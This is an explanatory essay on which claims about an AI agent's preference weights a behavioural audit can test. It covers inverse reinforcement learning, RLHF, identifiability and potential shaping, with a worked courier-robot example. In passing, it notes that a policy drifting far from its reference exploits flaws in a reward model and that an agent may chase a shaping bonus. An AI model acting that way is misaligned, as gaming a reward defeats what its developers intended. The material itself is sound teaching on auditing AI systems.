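# What an audit can verify about preference weights inferred from an agent's behaviour

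## What does an auditor infer about an agent's preferences, and from what data?

Preference inference means working out what an agent values from the choices it makes. Economists have long done this with people. A labour economist looks for a utility function that explains workers' choices between job offers, and a health economist studies physicians' treatment decisions to learn how they trade risk against benefit. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, gives these examples alongside one from engineering, where engineers infer a reward function from logs of expert drivers or helicopter pilots so that a machine can pursue it. In all these cases the data contain situations and actions but not the values behind the actions, which is why researchers call the problem an inverse one.

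An auditor of an AI agent, such as a robot or a language model that answers customers, has a record of the agent's choices and wants to infer how heavily it weighs one consideration against another, such as cost against delay or accuracy against politeness. Assigning a number to each consideration is difficult because quite different weights can lead to the same choices. As Skalse and Abate (2024) informally put it in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, there can be several reasons for doing one thing. Before anyone relies on such numbers, they need to know which statements about the weights the agent's choices could confirm or refute.

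### Rewards, policies and returns

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. It consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which specify how likely each next state s′ is after action a in state s. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, whatever happened earlier. A reward function R(s, a, s′) attaches a number to each step. A discount γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the rewards that come later, and the return is the discounted total over the whole course of events:

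G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The agent's policy π(a | s) describes its behaviour as the probability of each action in each state. The auditor models the agent as trying to achieve a high expected return. This is an assumption about how to describe the agent, and nothing inside the agent has to correspond to R.

Take a courier robot with one parcel. It can deliver the parcel unchecked, for a reward of 1, and the job ends there. Or it can request an inspection, for a reward of 0, and on the next step deliver the inspected parcel for a reward of 2. With γ = 0.9 the two returns are:

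- deliver unchecked: G = 1
- request inspection, then deliver: G = 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8

A robot that maximises its return will request the inspection, but this choice depends partly on the discount. At γ = 0.4, the inspected route would be worth only 0.8, and the robot would skip the inspection even with the same rewards.

A full reward function can be a table with millions of entries, so auditors usually want something shorter. They pick features, which are measurable properties of an outcome such as cost, delay or toxicity, collect them in a vector φ, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, R = θ·φ. The coefficients θ are the preference weights. Abbeel and Ng (2004) used this form for highway driving in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, with features such as collisions and keeping to the middle lane. They said they could drive competently but could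 not confidently write down a reward function for driving well, which is a good reason to infer the weights from a demonstration instead.

Because a return is a discounted sum of rewards, the same weights apply to it. The expected return of a policy is θ·μ(π), where μ(π) lists the policy's expected discounted total of each feature. If the courier has one feature each for an unchecked delivery, an inspection request and an inspected delivery, then θ = (1, 0, 2). The unchecked route accumulates (1, 0, 0) and the inspected route accumulates (0, 1, 0.9), so their expected returns are 1 and 1.8, as before.

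The same identity explains why a method can copy an agent well while getting its weights wrong. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm looks for a policy whose feature totals are close to the expert's. If the totals nearly match, the two policies earn nearly the same return under any weights of limited size, including the expert's true ones. Abbeel and Ng point out that this guarantee holds even if the algorithm never recovers the expert's reward function. Good imitation is enough for an engineer who wants a car that drives well, but it is weak evidence that the inferred preferences are faithful to the agent's. An auditor needs them to be faithful, as Skalse and Abate note of anyone who uses the method to understand an agent's motivations.

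### Two routes from choices to weights

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. To do so it needs a behavioural model, that is, an assumption about how rewards turn into actions. The simplest model has the agent always choose an optimal action, but people and machines make mistakes, and many methods assume a Boltzmann-rational agent instead:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)), summing over all available actions a′

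Here Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The inverse temperature β sets how consistently the agent picks the better option. When β is near zero, the agent chooses almost at random, and when β is large, it almost always picks the better one. For the courier with β = 1, the probability of requesting an inspection is exp(1.8) / (exp(1.8) + exp(1)) ≈ 0.69.

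An auditor runs this calculation backwards. If the robot requests an inspection on 69% of jobs and the auditor assumes β = 1, the value gap between the two options must be ln(0.69/0.31), or about 0.8.

Econometricians reached nearly the same formula from different assumptions. In their dynamic discrete choice models, the agent always takes the best option, but a private random shock alters the payoff of each option before it chooses. In maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the agent has no shocks and instead earns a bonus for keeping its choices random. Kang proves that, with matching conventions for the shocks and the bonus, the two models give the same probability to every record of states and actions. (Both value later steps with a softened maximum, whereas the Boltzmann formula uses the ordinary one. This makes no difference for the courier, since its second step offers no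 choice.) The equivalence lets auditors of machines use decades of econometric work on what choices can reveal. It also means that an auditor cannot tell from any log of choices which of the two models is true.

Preference learning starts from comparisons. Someone sees two items and says which is better, and the analyst looks for rewards that account for the answers. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model:

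P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The log-odds of preferring A to B equal A's reward minus B's. If a customer's reward is 2 for an inspected parcel and 1 for an uninspected one, the customer will prefer the inspected parcel with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) ≈ 0.73.

Language-model developers rely heavily on preference data. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), it is the most widely used kind of subjective feedback, largely because annotators can produce it at scale. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give a typical example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Two models were asked who the South African president is. One answered Jacob Zuma, while the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer. The prompt corresponds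 to the state and the response to the action. If the reward is linear, θ·φ, fitting it amounts to a logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features.

The features in such a model are usually the coordinates of the language model's internal representation of the text. Liu and colleagues count 4,096 of these in LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in the largest GPT-3. None of them is labelled "toxicity" or "delay", so an auditor who reports weights on named considerations has added a separate list of features, and that list is an assumption of the audit.

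### Whose reward is it?

Suppose an audit concludes that "the system values inspection more than speed". The sentence could refer to the reward that the developers used in training, to a reward model fitted to human judgements, or to the reward that best describes what the trained agent does. The evidence for each is different. A developer can look up the training reward in its own code, with no inference needed. A fitted reward model summarises the people who made the comparisons, and one can test it against more of their judgements. For the reward that describes the trained agent, the evidence is the agent's own choices, and this is the usual target of inverse reinforcement learning. (Comparisons can serve here too, provided the agent makes them.)

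In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training reward and the fitted reward model are closely linked. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) outlines the procedure. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions, fit a reward model to human preferences, and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective" for what people want. Other training methods don't use a model of human judgement. With verifiable rewards, for instance, the score depends on whether an answer is correct.

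The trained agent can depart from the training reward even when the training works perfectly. RLHF usually maximises the expected value of the reward r minus a penalty, τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy π_ref. Developers add the penalty because a policy that drifts too far tends to exploit flaws in the reward model. The best policy under this objective chooses each response with probability proportional to π_ref × exp(r/τ), so if two responses earn the same reward, the one that was more likely under π_ref remains more likely after training.

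Suppose the courier robot used to request inspections on 10% of jobs, and its developers now train it with τ = 1 on the two returns, 1 and 1.8. Training multiplies the odds of an inspection, initially 1 to 9, by exp(0.8) ≈ 2.2, so the robot now requests inspections on about 20% of jobs. An auditor who sees only the finished robot, and assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1, will find that it delivers unchecked on about 80% of jobs and conclude that it values the unchecked route more, by about 1.4. The training reward, however, is higher for the inspected route, by 0.8. Both figures are correct for the object they describe, but they imply opposite rankings of the two routes.

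### Too little data, and data that cannot decide

An inferred weight can be uncertain because the auditor has seen too few choices, which is an estimation problem that more observations can fix. Suppose the courier requests seven inspections in ten jobs. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, a 95% confidence interval for the gap in value between the two routes runs from roughly −0.5 to 2.2, so the auditor cannot be sure which route the courier favours. With 690 inspections in 1,000 jobs, the interval narrows to between 0.67 and 0.93.

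An auditor cannot learn the returns themselves by observing more jobs, only the difference between them. The gap of 0.8 could come from returns of 1.8 and 1 or from returns of 5.8 and 5. A robot with a reward of 5 for an unchecked delivery and about 6.44 for an inspected one would request inspections exactly as often as the original courier, however many jobs it did. In a simple example from Dufour and Hsiao (2008), the average of the data equals μ₁ − μ₂, so an analyst can determine that difference but cannot determine μ₁ or μ₂ separately without an outside assumption such as μ₂ = 3μ₁.

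Econometricians call this an identification problem. The economist Tjalling Koopmans separated it from estimation by asking what an analyst would still not know after unlimited observation. Manski, in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, concludes that more data of the same kind cannot help. The analyst needs stronger assumptions or a different kind of data.

Inferred rewards usually have this problem. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) observe in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions will often fit a data source equally well, even with infinite data, and that this applies to comparisons as well as demonstrations. A numerical experiment in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) recreates Koopmans's ideal conditions on a small scale, with ten states, five actions and a discount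 of 0.95. The algorithm receives the agent's exact policy and the exact transition probabilities, so there is no sampling error. It finds a reward that leads to almost the same policy as the true reward, but it cannot recover the true reward itself because the solution is not unique.

When Ng and Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), they identified a problem they called degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions can make the observed policy optimal. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, under which all behaviours earn the same return and are therefore optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) adds that observing the agent in more environments never rules out this reward. Ng and Russell chose among the candidates using tie-breaking rules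 that favour rewards under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by a wide margin. These rules give the auditor a single answer, but that answer depends on the rules, because the data fit the other candidates equally well.

The zero reward remains a candidate only because the auditor assumes that the agent acts optimally. A Boltzmann-rational courier with zero reward would request inspections on half its jobs, so a long record at 69% rules that reward out. Many other rewards remain possible under the Boltzmann model, including those produced by potential shaping, which adjusts the reward of each step without changing optimal behaviour. How much an auditor can infer depends on the behavioural model as well as the record, and the auditor has to fix both before asking whether a claim about the weights can be tested.

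## How can an auditor tell whether a claim about weights is testable?

Once the auditor has fixed the record and the behavioural model, they can check whether a claim about the weights is testable by looking for two reward functions that would produce the same record, with the claim true for only one of them. If such a pair exists, no amount of that data will show whether the claim is true.

Suppose someone claims that the courier robot gets a return of exactly 1 from an unchecked delivery. An auditor can't test this claim, because with β = 1, a 69% inspection rate fits returns of 1 for the unchecked route and 1.8 for the inspected one, but it also fits 5 and 5.8. The inspected route's return is 0.8 higher in every pair that fits the record, so an auditor can test the claim that this route is worth more to the courier, and that claim is true.

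### The criterion

Skalse and colleagues express the idea with two functions. The function f takes a reward function and gives the data that an auditor would see, in unlimited quantity, if the agent had that reward. For the courier, f(R) is the long-run inspection rate. The function g takes a reward function and gives the answer to the auditor's question, which for a claim is "true" or "false". The data can settle the claim exactly when, for all reward functions R₁ and R₂,

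f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

The function f sorts all possible reward functions into groups, called equivalence classes, with two rewards in the same group if they give the same data. The function g sorts the same rewards by their answer to the question. The data determine the answer if every group made by f lies wholly inside one group made by g.

The question can also be about a number or a policy. An engineer who only wants an optimal policy can tolerate a lot of ambiguity in the reward, as long as all the rewards that fit the data have the same optimal policies. According to *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), reward learning has succeeded mainly at imitation and at designing rewards, and ambiguity is the main obstacle to its other uses, such as inferring preferences.

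An auditor can show that a claim fails the test with one pair of rewards. Showing that it passes is harder, because the argument must cover every reward in the equivalence class and so needs a complete description of that class. Skalse and colleagues give such descriptions, with proofs, for several common kinds of data.

The condition covers every reward the agent might have, so an auditor can use it to choose a data source before collecting any data. Once the data is collected, only the rewards that fit it matter, and it may settle a claim that the source was not guaranteed to settle. Suppose a courier never makes mistakes and cares only about keeping cost and delay low, trading one against the other at a fixed rate. The auditor wants to test the claim that an hour is worth more than €3 to the courier, but can offer it only the choice of paying €5 to arrive an hour sooner. If the courier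 pays, an hour is worth at least €5 to it, so the claim is true. If it refuses, an hour is worth at most €5, so the claim could still be true or false.

Skalse and colleagues note that their analysis assumes unlimited data and a correct behavioural model. With limited data, a claim can pass the test and still be uncertain after ten jobs. If the courier is not Boltzmann-rational, f does not model its behaviour correctly, and the auditor learns little about the courier from a pass.

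### Comparing data sources

The same condition ranks data sources. When it holds, Skalse and colleagues write f ≤ g and say that f is no more ambiguous than g. If f and g are both data sources, f ≤ g means that anyone with the data from f could work out what g would have shown. If g is a use for the data, it means that the ambiguity of f does no harm in that use.

Some pairs of data sources can't be ranked by ambiguity, so the ordering is only partial. For example, if the courier can also leave the parcel at the depot, one log might record its choices between unchecked and inspected delivery, and another its choices between unchecked delivery and the depot. Each log reveals a gap in value that the other does not. Skalse and colleagues prove that two unranked sources are always less ambiguous together than either is alone. Here, the combined logs also reveal the gap between inspected delivery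 and the depot, though not the returns themselves. Skalse and colleagues also found that most data sources share similar ambiguities within a fixed environment, so collecting several kinds may help less than an auditor would hope.

Anything computed from the data is at least as ambiguous as the data itself. Suppose the courier's operator withholds the inspection rate and tells the auditor only that the robot inspects most parcels. The auditor can no longer infer a gap of 0.8, because any positive gap fits, and further calculation can't recover the lost information. In symbols, if g(R) = h(f(R)) for some function h, then f ≤ g, meaning that g is at least as ambiguous as f. Skalse and Abate point out that if an intermediate result, such as a table of Q-values, is too ambiguous for some purpose, everything derived from it is too ambiguous as well. This also applies to weights that an algorithm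 computes from the record, even if it reports them to three decimal places.

### The same test in measurement theory

Measurement theorists had arrived at this test decades earlier, after a dispute about whether psychologists could measure sensations. Robinson (1963), in *A Set-Theoretical Approach to Empirical Meaningfulness of Measurement Statements*, recounts that a British committee examined the question in the 1930s, and that one of its members, the physicist Norman Campbell, argued that virtually no psychological phenomenon could be measured. The psychologist S. S. Stevens responded with a more general theory, which classifies scales by their admissible changes, meaning changes to the numbers that leave an equally good scale. For mass, one may change only the unit, while for ordinary temperature scales one may also change the zero point. For the hardness of minerals, where the only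 evidence is which mineral scratches which, any change that keeps the order is admissible.

The philosopher Patrick Suppes turned this into a test for individual statements. In *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic* (1959), he proposed that a statement about measured quantities is empirically meaningful only if its truth value stays the same under every admissible change of scale. In his example, a physicist asked whether the mass of the sun is greater than 10⁶ would want to know the unit, but would say yes if asked whether the sun has at least ten times the mass of the earth. *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) made this condition the definition of a meaningful numerical statement.

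Temperature shows how the test works. The claim that a 40°F day is twice as hot as a 20°F day fails, because in Celsius the two temperatures are 4.4 and −6.7, and their ratio is negative. Suppes and Zinnes contrast this with a ratio of differences. If the maximum temperatures on three successive days are 60, 79 and 99°F, the first rise is 19 degrees and the second is 20, a ratio of 0.95. In Celsius the rises are about 10.6 and 11.1, and the ratio is still 0.95, because subtracting the temperatures cancels the zero point and dividing the differences cancels the unit.

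If the auditor does not know β, adding the same number to all the courier's returns changes no choice, and neither does doubling every gap between them while halving β. Suppose the returns are 1.8 for an inspected delivery, 1 for an unchecked one and 0.6 for the depot. The claim that an inspected delivery is worth 1.8 times an unchecked one is untestable, like the claim that one day is twice as hot as another, because adding a constant changes the ratio without changing any choice. The claim that the gap between inspected and unchecked delivery (0.8) is twice the gap between unchecked delivery and the depot (0.4) is testable, because neither change affects the ratio of the gaps.

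Scores that only rank things support even fewer claims. Suppes gives the example of a psychologist who divides such test scores by age. A seven-year-old scores 3 and a twelve-year-old scores 7, so the older child has the higher ratio, 0.58 against 0.43. Since only the order of the scores means anything, the psychologist could have recorded the 3 as a 6. The younger child would then have the higher ratio, 0.86. An auditor who divided each response's rank by its length or price would have the same problem.

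In both fields, a claim is testable if it is true under every numerical description that fits the evidence equally well, or false under every one. This is harder to check for rewards, because the changes that leave behaviour the same can depend on the environment's transition probabilities and the discount, so an auditor can't rely on a short, fixed list of changes. Roberts (1980), in *On Luce's Theory of Meaningfulness*, argues that measurement theorists must consider all the mappings of a system into itself that preserve its structure, including those that can't be reversed. Similarly, an auditor who tries only shifts and rescalings of the reward may pass a claim that is false under another reward that fits the behaviour equally well.

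### Two objections to the test

One objection is that the test excludes only careless wording, because anyone can make a failed statement pass by writing its hidden constants into it. *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement* gives an example. The two days described earlier are 22.22 and 11.11 Celsius degrees warmer than 0°F (−17.78°C), so the warmer day is twice as far above 0°F as the other on either scale.

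Naming a zero point can make a claim about ratios of weights testable, but it also changes the claim. Suppes and Zinnes discuss a simpler repair, naming the Fahrenheit scale in a claim about temperature, and reply that the result is true or false but describes the weather relative to an arbitrary choice. With the depot as the zero point, an inspected delivery is worth three times an unchecked one (1.2 against 0.4), whereas the original claim put the ratio at 1.8. An auditor can test the new claim if the record includes choices involving the depot. If it doesn't, the depot's value is unknown and the new claim can't be tested either. Looking for a missing zero point is still useful, because a failed claim often lacks only that, and auditors can collect data about one.

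The other objection is that a statement can pass the test without meaning much. Suppes noticed that when no unit is specified, "the mass of this object is 4" and its denial both fail, but "the mass is either 4 or not 4" passes because it is always true. Suppes and Zinnes concede in a footnote that their condition may be necessary for meaning but not sufficient. For auditors, labelling is a more serious problem. Even if every reward that fits the behaviour puts a negative weight on a feature called "toxicity", the test cannot detect that the feature only counts swear words. Falmagne and Narens (1983) describe invariance as "ill-understood but important and useful", which seems fair, since failing the test is still a good reason to withhold a claim.

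### Is there a true reward behind the choices?

People disagree about what is wrong with a claim that fails. Adams, Fagot and Robinson (1965), in *A theory of appropriate statistics*, allow that it may have no meaning, or that it may have a meaning but no empirical significance. Which of these applies to a claim about weights depends on what a reward function is supposed to be.

On a realist view, the agent has a true reward that the data fail to reveal. Skalse and colleagues' framework, for example, starts from a true reward R*. The best case for realism is a machine that stores its reward. Suppose two courier robots plan by looking up rewards in a table. One table lists 1 for an unchecked delivery and the other lists 5, and the remaining entries are adjusted so that the robots behave identically. No one could tell the robots apart from a log of their choices, but an engineer could open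 the two files and read the numbers. The claim that a courier's reward for an unchecked delivery is 1 is therefore true of only the first robot, even if no one ever opens the files.

In *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (2002), the philosopher Christian List calls a claim underdetermined if it is consistent with the evidence but does not follow from it. The claim is indeterminate if, in addition, no fact makes it or one of its rivals correct. The philosopher W. V. Quine held that physical theories are underdetermined but not indeterminate, and a realist would say the same of rewards. Coakley's *Interpersonal Comparisons of the Good* similarly argues that comparing people's welfare is a problem of knowledge rather than an impossibility.

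The alternative is that a reward function only summarises choices. If two functions summarise the same choices, asking which is the true one is then a mistake, like asking whether Celsius or Fahrenheit is the true temperature scale. Suppes and Zinnes point out that if the choice between those scales were not arbitrary, some meteorological experiment could decide it, and they take the absurdity of such an experiment as direct evidence that the choice is arbitrary. Many economists have thought about utility in this way. List quotes Kenneth Arrow's view that comparing utilities between people "has no meaning", and William Stanley Jevons's earlier remark that one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another, but nobody could discover this if the difference were the same in every direction.

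This summary view suits a trained language model well, because training adjusts the model's parameters until its responses score highly and doesn't require a reward function inside the model. Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, distinguishes mechanistic models, which reflect a theory of how something works, from descriptive models, which summarise data. Hand observes that people can predict accurately without understanding the mechanism, just as they can drive well without knowing how a car works. Weights that predict a language model's choices may therefore be purely descriptive.

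An auditor who has only a log of choices should withhold a failed claim, whether they are a realist or hold the summary view. A realist then has a reason to ask for access to the system's internals, while someone who holds the summary view will restate the claim or drop it. It therefore helps to find out whether the system consults an explicit reward model when it acts. For example, it might draft several responses and return the one that the reward model scores highest.

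If the system has an explicit reward model, the realist view is better, because the scores exist and an engineer can read them. But if the developers fitted the reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, adding 3 to every score would change neither its fit to the comparisons nor the choice of response, so the absolute size of a score doesn't show how much the response matters. If the developers used the reward model only in training, its scores show the training reward, which may differ from the reward that best describes the trained agent. If the system has no explicit reward model, it seems best to treat the inferred weights as a summary of behaviour until someone finds a mechanism that corresponds to them.

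An auditor doesn't have to apply the same view of measurement to every system. *Measurement in Science*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes realism and its rivals as mostly complementary perspectives.

If the data fix each model's weights only up to a positive factor of its own, an auditor can compare the signs of two models' weights but not their sizes. Suppose model A has a weight of −2 on toxicity and model B has −3. Doubling all of A's weights changes none of its choices but turns the −2 into −4, so an auditor cannot test whether B penalises toxicity more than A does. The auditor can still test whether both models penalise toxicity, because multiplying a weight by a positive factor never changes its sign.

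List argues that such comparisons remain possible even though the evidence does not determine them. An added assumption can settle them, such as a fixed link between utility and something observable, or a special moral significance for certain outcomes. List also reports a proposal by the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who sets each person's top preference at 1 and bottom preference at 0 when utility is understood as the satisfaction of preferences. An auditor could do the same for two models that choose from the same set of responses. The data would not support this convention over another, but readers could see and dispute it, and the comparison would have a definite meaning even on the summary view.

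### Three verdicts

An auditor can now give each claim one of three verdicts. The verdicts assume unlimited data, so they don't cover uncertainty from a short record. They also assume that the audit's behavioural model is correct, which in these examples means that the courier is Boltzmann-rational with an unknown β.

- **Settled by the data.** Every reward that fits gives the claim the same truth value. If the courier inspects 69% of its parcels, the inspected route is worth more to it than the unchecked one, whatever β is.
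- **Settled only under a stated assumption.** The rewards that fit disagree, but a further assumption brings them into agreement. The claim that the inspected route is ahead by more than 0.5 is true if β = 1, which makes the gap 0.8, and false if β = 2, which makes it 0.4. The auditor should state the value of β as part of the claim and explain what supports it.
- **Not settled by any data of this kind.** The rewards that fit disagree, and the auditor has no independent support for an assumption that would bring them into agreement. The claim that the return from an unchecked delivery is exactly 1 belongs here. An auditor could simply assume that the return is 1, but that would be assuming the claim itself. If the robot has a reward table, reading it might settle the matter, but that is a different kind of data.

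## Which reward functions produce exactly the same behaviour?

Adding the same number to all of an agent's returns leaves its behaviour unchanged. When the agent acts over several steps, so does moving reward from one step to another while keeping the total the same. Skalse and colleagues identified all the kinds of change that preserve behaviour under the standard behavioural models. There are only a few, but one of them can turn a positive weight into a negative one.

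### Potential shaping

Developers sometimes add extra rewards during training to guide an agent towards its goal, such as a bonus for getting halfway. The danger is that the agent learns to chase the bonus instead. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, investigated which additions leave the best behaviour unchanged. Their answer, potential shaping, uses a function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential. Any state in which the task is over has potential 0. The new reward for a step from s to s′ is

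R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

An agent that enters a state collects that state's potential, discounted by one step, and pays it back on leaving. To see that this never changes behaviour, take any course of events through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The extra terms add this to the return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against −γΦ(s₁) from the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on down the line. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the task ends, the final state has potential 0. If it never ends, γⁿ shrinks towards zero. In both cases the new return is

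G′ = G − Φ(s₀)

The difference depends only on where the agent starts, so every policy loses the same amount and the best policy stays the same.

The same argument applies from any later state, so the value of each action becomes Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s), which shifts all the actions in a state by the same amount. In the Boltzmann formula, this multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(−βΦ(s)), which cancels, so a Boltzmann-rational agent chooses every action, including mistaken ones, with exactly the same probability as before. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for maximum-causal-entropy policies, which come from the model where the agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices random.

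The proof doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so potential shaping leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment with the same discount. Ng and colleagues also showed that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other addition can make a worse policy look best. The reason in the case without discounting, according to course slides from Brown University (2024), is that the added rewards must sum to zero around any loop. If a robot got a bonus for each inspection request and could cancel requests freely, it could collect bonuses for ever by requesting and cancelling. Under potential shaping, cancelling would subtract exactly what requesting had added.

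### The courier's weight changes sign

Take the courier's original rewards of 1 for an unchecked delivery, 0 for an inspection request and 2 for an inspected delivery, and give the state "inspected" a potential of 3 and every other state a potential of 0. With γ = 0.9, the new rewards are:

- deliver unchecked: 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1
- request an inspection: 0 + 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7
- deliver the inspected parcel: 2 + 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −1

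The reward for delivering an inspected parcel has changed from 2 to −1, but the inspected route still returns 2.7 + 0.9 × (−1) = 1.8, and the unchecked route still returns 1. So with β = 1, the robot still requests inspections on 69% of its jobs.

Several sentences that might appear in an audit fail the test because of this one calculation:

- "The courier places a positive weight on delivering inspected parcels." The weight is 2 under one reward and −1 under the other.
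- "The courier doesn't care about the inspection request itself." The weight is 0 or 2.7.
- "The courier gets more from handing over an inspected parcel than an unchecked one." This is true of 2 and 1, but false of −1 and 1.
- "The courier gives up reward now to gain more later." Under the original reward, it passes up 1 and waits for 2. Under the shaped reward, it takes 2.7 at once and pays for it afterwards.

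The claim that the courier favours the inspected route over the unchecked one does hold under both rewards.

The auditor wants three weights, but the record supplies only one number, the gap of 0.8 between the two routes. Any weights fit the record if the weight on the request, plus 0.9 times the weight on an inspected delivery, minus the weight on an unchecked delivery, equals 0.8. Two of the three weights can therefore take any value, and these two free choices correspond to the potentials of the two states in which the job isn't over. A potential of −4 at the start and about −4.44 in the "inspected" state produces the rewards of 5 for an unchecked delivery and about 6.44 for an inspected one, which fit the same record.

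A developer might well have written the shaped reward, even though nobody would set out to build a courier that dislikes delivering parcels. Ng and colleagues give methods for building potentials out of subgoals, and an inspection is a natural subgoal for a courier. A developer who wanted the robot to learn faster could have added exactly this bonus. An auditor may still prefer the simpler reward, but the audit should state that preference as an assumption.

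Watching the robot learn may not help either. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares a learner that receives potential-based shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with Q-values set from the same potential. The two make the same updates throughout learning, and under a broad category of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable. An auditor who has a log of the training run but doesn't know the initial Q-values could therefore mistake one for the other.

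Adding a constant to every reward preserves behaviour only in some environments. If a task never ends, giving every state a potential of k adds (γ − 1)k to the reward at each step. With γ = 0.9 and k = −10, every reward rises by 1 and behaviour stays the same. The courier's job does end, and its final state must keep a potential of 0, so shaping cannot add the same constant to every reward. Adding 1 to all three rewards gives returns of 2 and 3.7, because the robot receives the extra 1 twice on the inspected route. The gap grows from 0.8 to 1.7, and the robot would request inspections on about 85% of jobs. An auditor who subtracts the average from a table of inferred rewards can therefore change the behaviour that the table predicts.

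### Moving reward between the outcomes of one action

Potential shaping moves reward between steps. Reward can also move between the possible outcomes of a single step. Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution, where S′ stands for the uncertain next state, and a plainer name is successor redistribution. Two rewards differ by successor redistribution if every action in every state has the same average reward under both:

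E[R₁(s, a, S′)] = E[R₂(s, a, S′)]

Suppose the customer is at home for 80% of unchecked deliveries and out for 20%. A reward of 1.5 for finding the customer at home and −1 for finding nobody averages 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 1. A reward of 0.5 for finding the customer at home and 3 for finding nobody also averages 1. The courier chooses actions by expected return, so both rewards produce the same behaviour, and the claim that the courier would rather find the customer at home fails the test.

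This matters because auditors often want to know about outcomes, such as how bad a failed delivery is for an agent that only chose an action that sometimes led to one. Comparing actions with different odds does not solve the problem by itself. Suppose the courier can deliver in the morning, when 80% of customers are at home, or in the evening, when 95% are. The reward for an empty house could still differ between the two actions, so the auditor could shift reward between the outcomes of each action separately, keeping that action's expected reward the same. If the auditor assumes that an outcome is worth the same whichever action led to it, and the job ends there, the courier's choices between morning and evening reveal how much it prefers to find someone at home.

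Many methods avoid successor redistribution by defining rewards on the state and action alone, R(s, a). Skalse and colleagues point out that this leaves no outcome-specific rewards to redistribute, but that the assumption may or may not be warranted. An auditor who uses it should read an inferred reward of 1 as an average over the action's possible outcomes. The argument also relies on the agent caring only about averages. A risk-averse courier might treat a sure 1 differently from a gamble worth 1 on average, so its choices could distinguish rewards that are equivalent for an agent that maximises expected return.

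### What an agent that never errs leaves open

If the agent always chooses the best action, its behaviour shows which actions are best and nothing about how far behind the others are. The class of equivalent rewards is then much larger. Skalse and colleagues describe it with optimality-preserving transformations. A reward R₂ is such a transformation of R₁ if there is a function Ψ, which gives a number to each state, such that for every state and action

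E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality exactly when action a is optimal under R₁. Ψ acts as a new value function. The analyst may choose it freely, set the rewards of the optimal actions so that they just reach it, and let every other action fall short by any amount.

If a courier always requests an inspection and the other rewards are as before, the reward for an unchecked delivery can be anything below 1.8. An auditor can therefore say that this courier prefers the inspected route, but not by how much. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number and applying any potential shaping are also optimality-preserving transformations.

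When an agent has more than two options, its behaviour may not show how the reward function ranks the ones it doesn't choose. Suppose the courier can also leave the parcel at the depot for a return of 0.6. Unchecked delivery is then the second-best option and the depot the worst. Changing the reward for an unchecked delivery from 1 to −100 reverses that order, but the courier still requests an inspection every time.

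The description depends on two assumptions about ties. The first is that an agent with several equally good actions takes each of them at least sometimes. This excludes the zero reward, which would otherwise fit any optimal behaviour. Under zero reward all actions are equally good, so a courier would have to deliver unchecked sometimes. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be demanding. The second is that the exact probabilities with which an agent breaks ties carry no information about its rewards. Without this assumption, an agent could in principle encode its entire reward function in the decimal places of one probability, and an auditor who knew the code could read it off.

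### Steps the agent never takes

So far we have assumed that the auditor knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise. A real auditor has only a log of what happened, which leaves more freedom in the reward. Skalse and colleagues call this additional freedom masking, where the reward can take any value on some set of steps. If no road leads to a closed depot, the courier's reward for delivering there could be a million or minus a million, and the log would look the same.

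How much of the reward this affects depends on the agent. A Boltzmann-rational courier tries every action with some probability, so in an unlimited log it visits every state it can reach from its starting point. The mask then covers only unreachable steps. An agent that always acts optimally may avoid many states it could reach, and its behaviour puts almost no constraint on the rewards there.

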